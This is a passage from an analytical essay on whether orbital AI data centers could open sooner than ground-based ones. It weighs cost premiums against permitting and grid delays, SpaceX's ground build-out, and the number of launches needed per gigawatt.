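The main reply to these warnings is that cost may not be the deciding factor. AI companies want more computing than they can get, and a data center on the ground may have to wait years for permits and a grid connection. A buyer might therefore pay more for capacity in orbit if it came sooner. Jordi Visser of the investment research firm 22V Research goes furthest, arguing that building on land might be more complicated than building in space.

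Liverance (2026), in *Good News For SpaceX Investors*, adds that an orbital data center could cost $5 billion, compared with $60 billion on Earth. If both figures are for a gigawatt, $5 billion would pay for less than a fifth of the chips. The argument about delay works even if an orbital data center costs more than one on the ground.

How much more a buyer would pay depends on how profitable the capacity is. If new ground capacity pays for itself in a year, as SpaceX's finance chief suggests, each year of earlier operation is worth roughly the cost of the whole ground facility. A rough formula follows, which none of these sources uses:

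years sooner needed = (orbital cost ÷ ground cost − 1) × payback time on the ground

With a payback time of one year, an orbital data center that costs 1.5 times as much as a ground one would have to open six months sooner. At three times the cost, it would have to open two years sooner, and at Corio's figure of 100 times, 99 years sooner. The formula favors orbit because it counts all the income from the extra time as a gain, although a delayed ground project would still earn much of that income later, with newer chips.

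The reply has some support in SemiAnalysis's figures. SemiAnalysis estimates that ground servers cost about $85,000 per chip, including the building. To earn that back in a year, the owner would need about $9.70 per chip-hour, before running costs. That falls between SemiAnalysis's two estimates for a chip in orbit, $8.64 and $10.91 an hour. If rents were that high for five years, an orbital operator could almost cover its costs at 2026 launch prices. However, rents this high reflect a shortage, which new ground data centers will help relieve.

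Data centers on the ground do face delays. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local measure on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*, and opponents of data centers cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. TechRadar has reported that half of planned American projects face delay or cancellation. It adds that utilities now make developers prove a data center is real before connecting it, so some projects in the queue would probably never have been built anyway.

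Corio replied that companies can solve these problems on the ground. She said that the United States has enough power and that the bottlenecks are permits and the studies utilities do before connecting a large customer. She blamed much of the local opposition on newer, less experienced developers. She said Google pays in advance for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states, posts bonds to guarantee the restoration of its sites, and no longer asks local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements.

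TechRadar fairly objects that established companies such as Oracle have met local resistance too. Good behavior by Google also can't undo a restriction that voters have already approved. But the measures are local, so a developer who loses in one town can usually look for another instead of turning to orbit, though the search takes time.

### Whether satellites could arrive sooner

The argument from delay works only if companies can build, launch and license orbital data centers faster than ground ones. Production is the first difficulty, as the experts in the Reuters story noted. SpaceX makes more satellites than anyone else, and in 2025 it launched about 1,900 tons of its own payload. At the Starlink ratio of 20.5 kg per kilowatt, those satellites had about 93 MW of solar power in total.

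SpaceX is building far faster on the ground. In the SemiAnalysis article *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that the company has 3.6 GW of data centers under construction and plans about 13 GW for 2027. SemiAnalysis has identified sites for more than 9 GW of that 13 GW. At the planned pace, SpaceX would add 93 MW in under three days. One of its buildings in Memphis is taking about five months, and the next, across the state line in Mississippi, should take about four.

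SpaceX has also found ways around the delays that are supposed to push computing into space. Its AI business, xAI, avoided waiting for grid connections and permits by using truck-mounted gas turbines. SemiAnalysis expects data centers with their own power supplies to exceed 40 GW by 2028. This approach has drawn complaints about noise, and SpaceX is now trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Memphis site, partly to house construction workers. But SpaceX has the best access to rockets and is still choosing to build its next several gigawatts on the ground. That choice is stronger evidence about which option is faster than any forecast by its chief executive.

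Launching the satellites would take a long time even if factories could make them. The next table shows how many flights a gigawatt would need at the Starlink ratio and at the independent middle design's 41 kg per kilowatt. It uses the earlier estimate of New Glenn's payload to a sun-synchronous orbit.

| Rocket and load | Flights per gigawatt at 20.5 kg/kW | Flights per gigawatt at 41 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
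| New Glenn, 36 tons | 570 | 1,140 |
| Starship, 100 tons | 205 | 410 |
| Starship, 200 tons | 103 | 205 |

Musk has written that the computing SpaceX deploys in orbit each month will probably overtake ground computing around the end of 2028. Even if he meant only SpaceX's own ground capacity, SpaceX would have to match about 1.1 GW a month, based on the 2027 plan. At his target of 10 kg per kilowatt, that would mean launching about 11,000 tons a month, more than twice what the world launched in all of 2025. This would take about 54 Starship flights a month carrying 200 tons each, compared with the four SpaceX made in 2026 up to mid-November.

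Google would also have to find someone willing to sell it the flights. Baiju Bhatt, founder of the orbital computing startup Cowboy Space, expects rockets to be "very, very scarce" in three or four years and thinks rocket companies will favor their own payloads, according to Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers*. Bhatt was raising $275 million to build his own rockets, so he had a financial interest in predicting scarcity, but the shortage of launches in 2026 suggests that he is right.

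Orbital data centers face fewer permitting delays for now, which Forethought counts among their advantages. One federal license can cover thousands of satellites, whereas a ground developer needs approval at every site. But SpaceX still needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission for its million satellites, and NASA has objected to Blue Origin's planned 51,600 and to other orbital data centers because it is concerned about interference with crewed spaceflight and scientific satellites. In CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*, an expert said that orbital data centers "would be visible from everybody's backyard." A town can refuse a ground data center but not a satellite, so opponents would probably take their case to federal regulators and Congress.

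A ground project can therefore be delayed by several years and still open first. Suppose a company applied for a one-gigawatt site in December 2026, waited three years for permits and a grid connection, and then built for a year, more than twice as long as SpaceX needs for one of its buildings. The site would open at the end of 2030. To have a gigawatt in orbit by then, Google would need at least 100 fully loaded Starship launches, or 570 New Glenn launches, in the 21 months after its first rack-scale satellites are due to fly.
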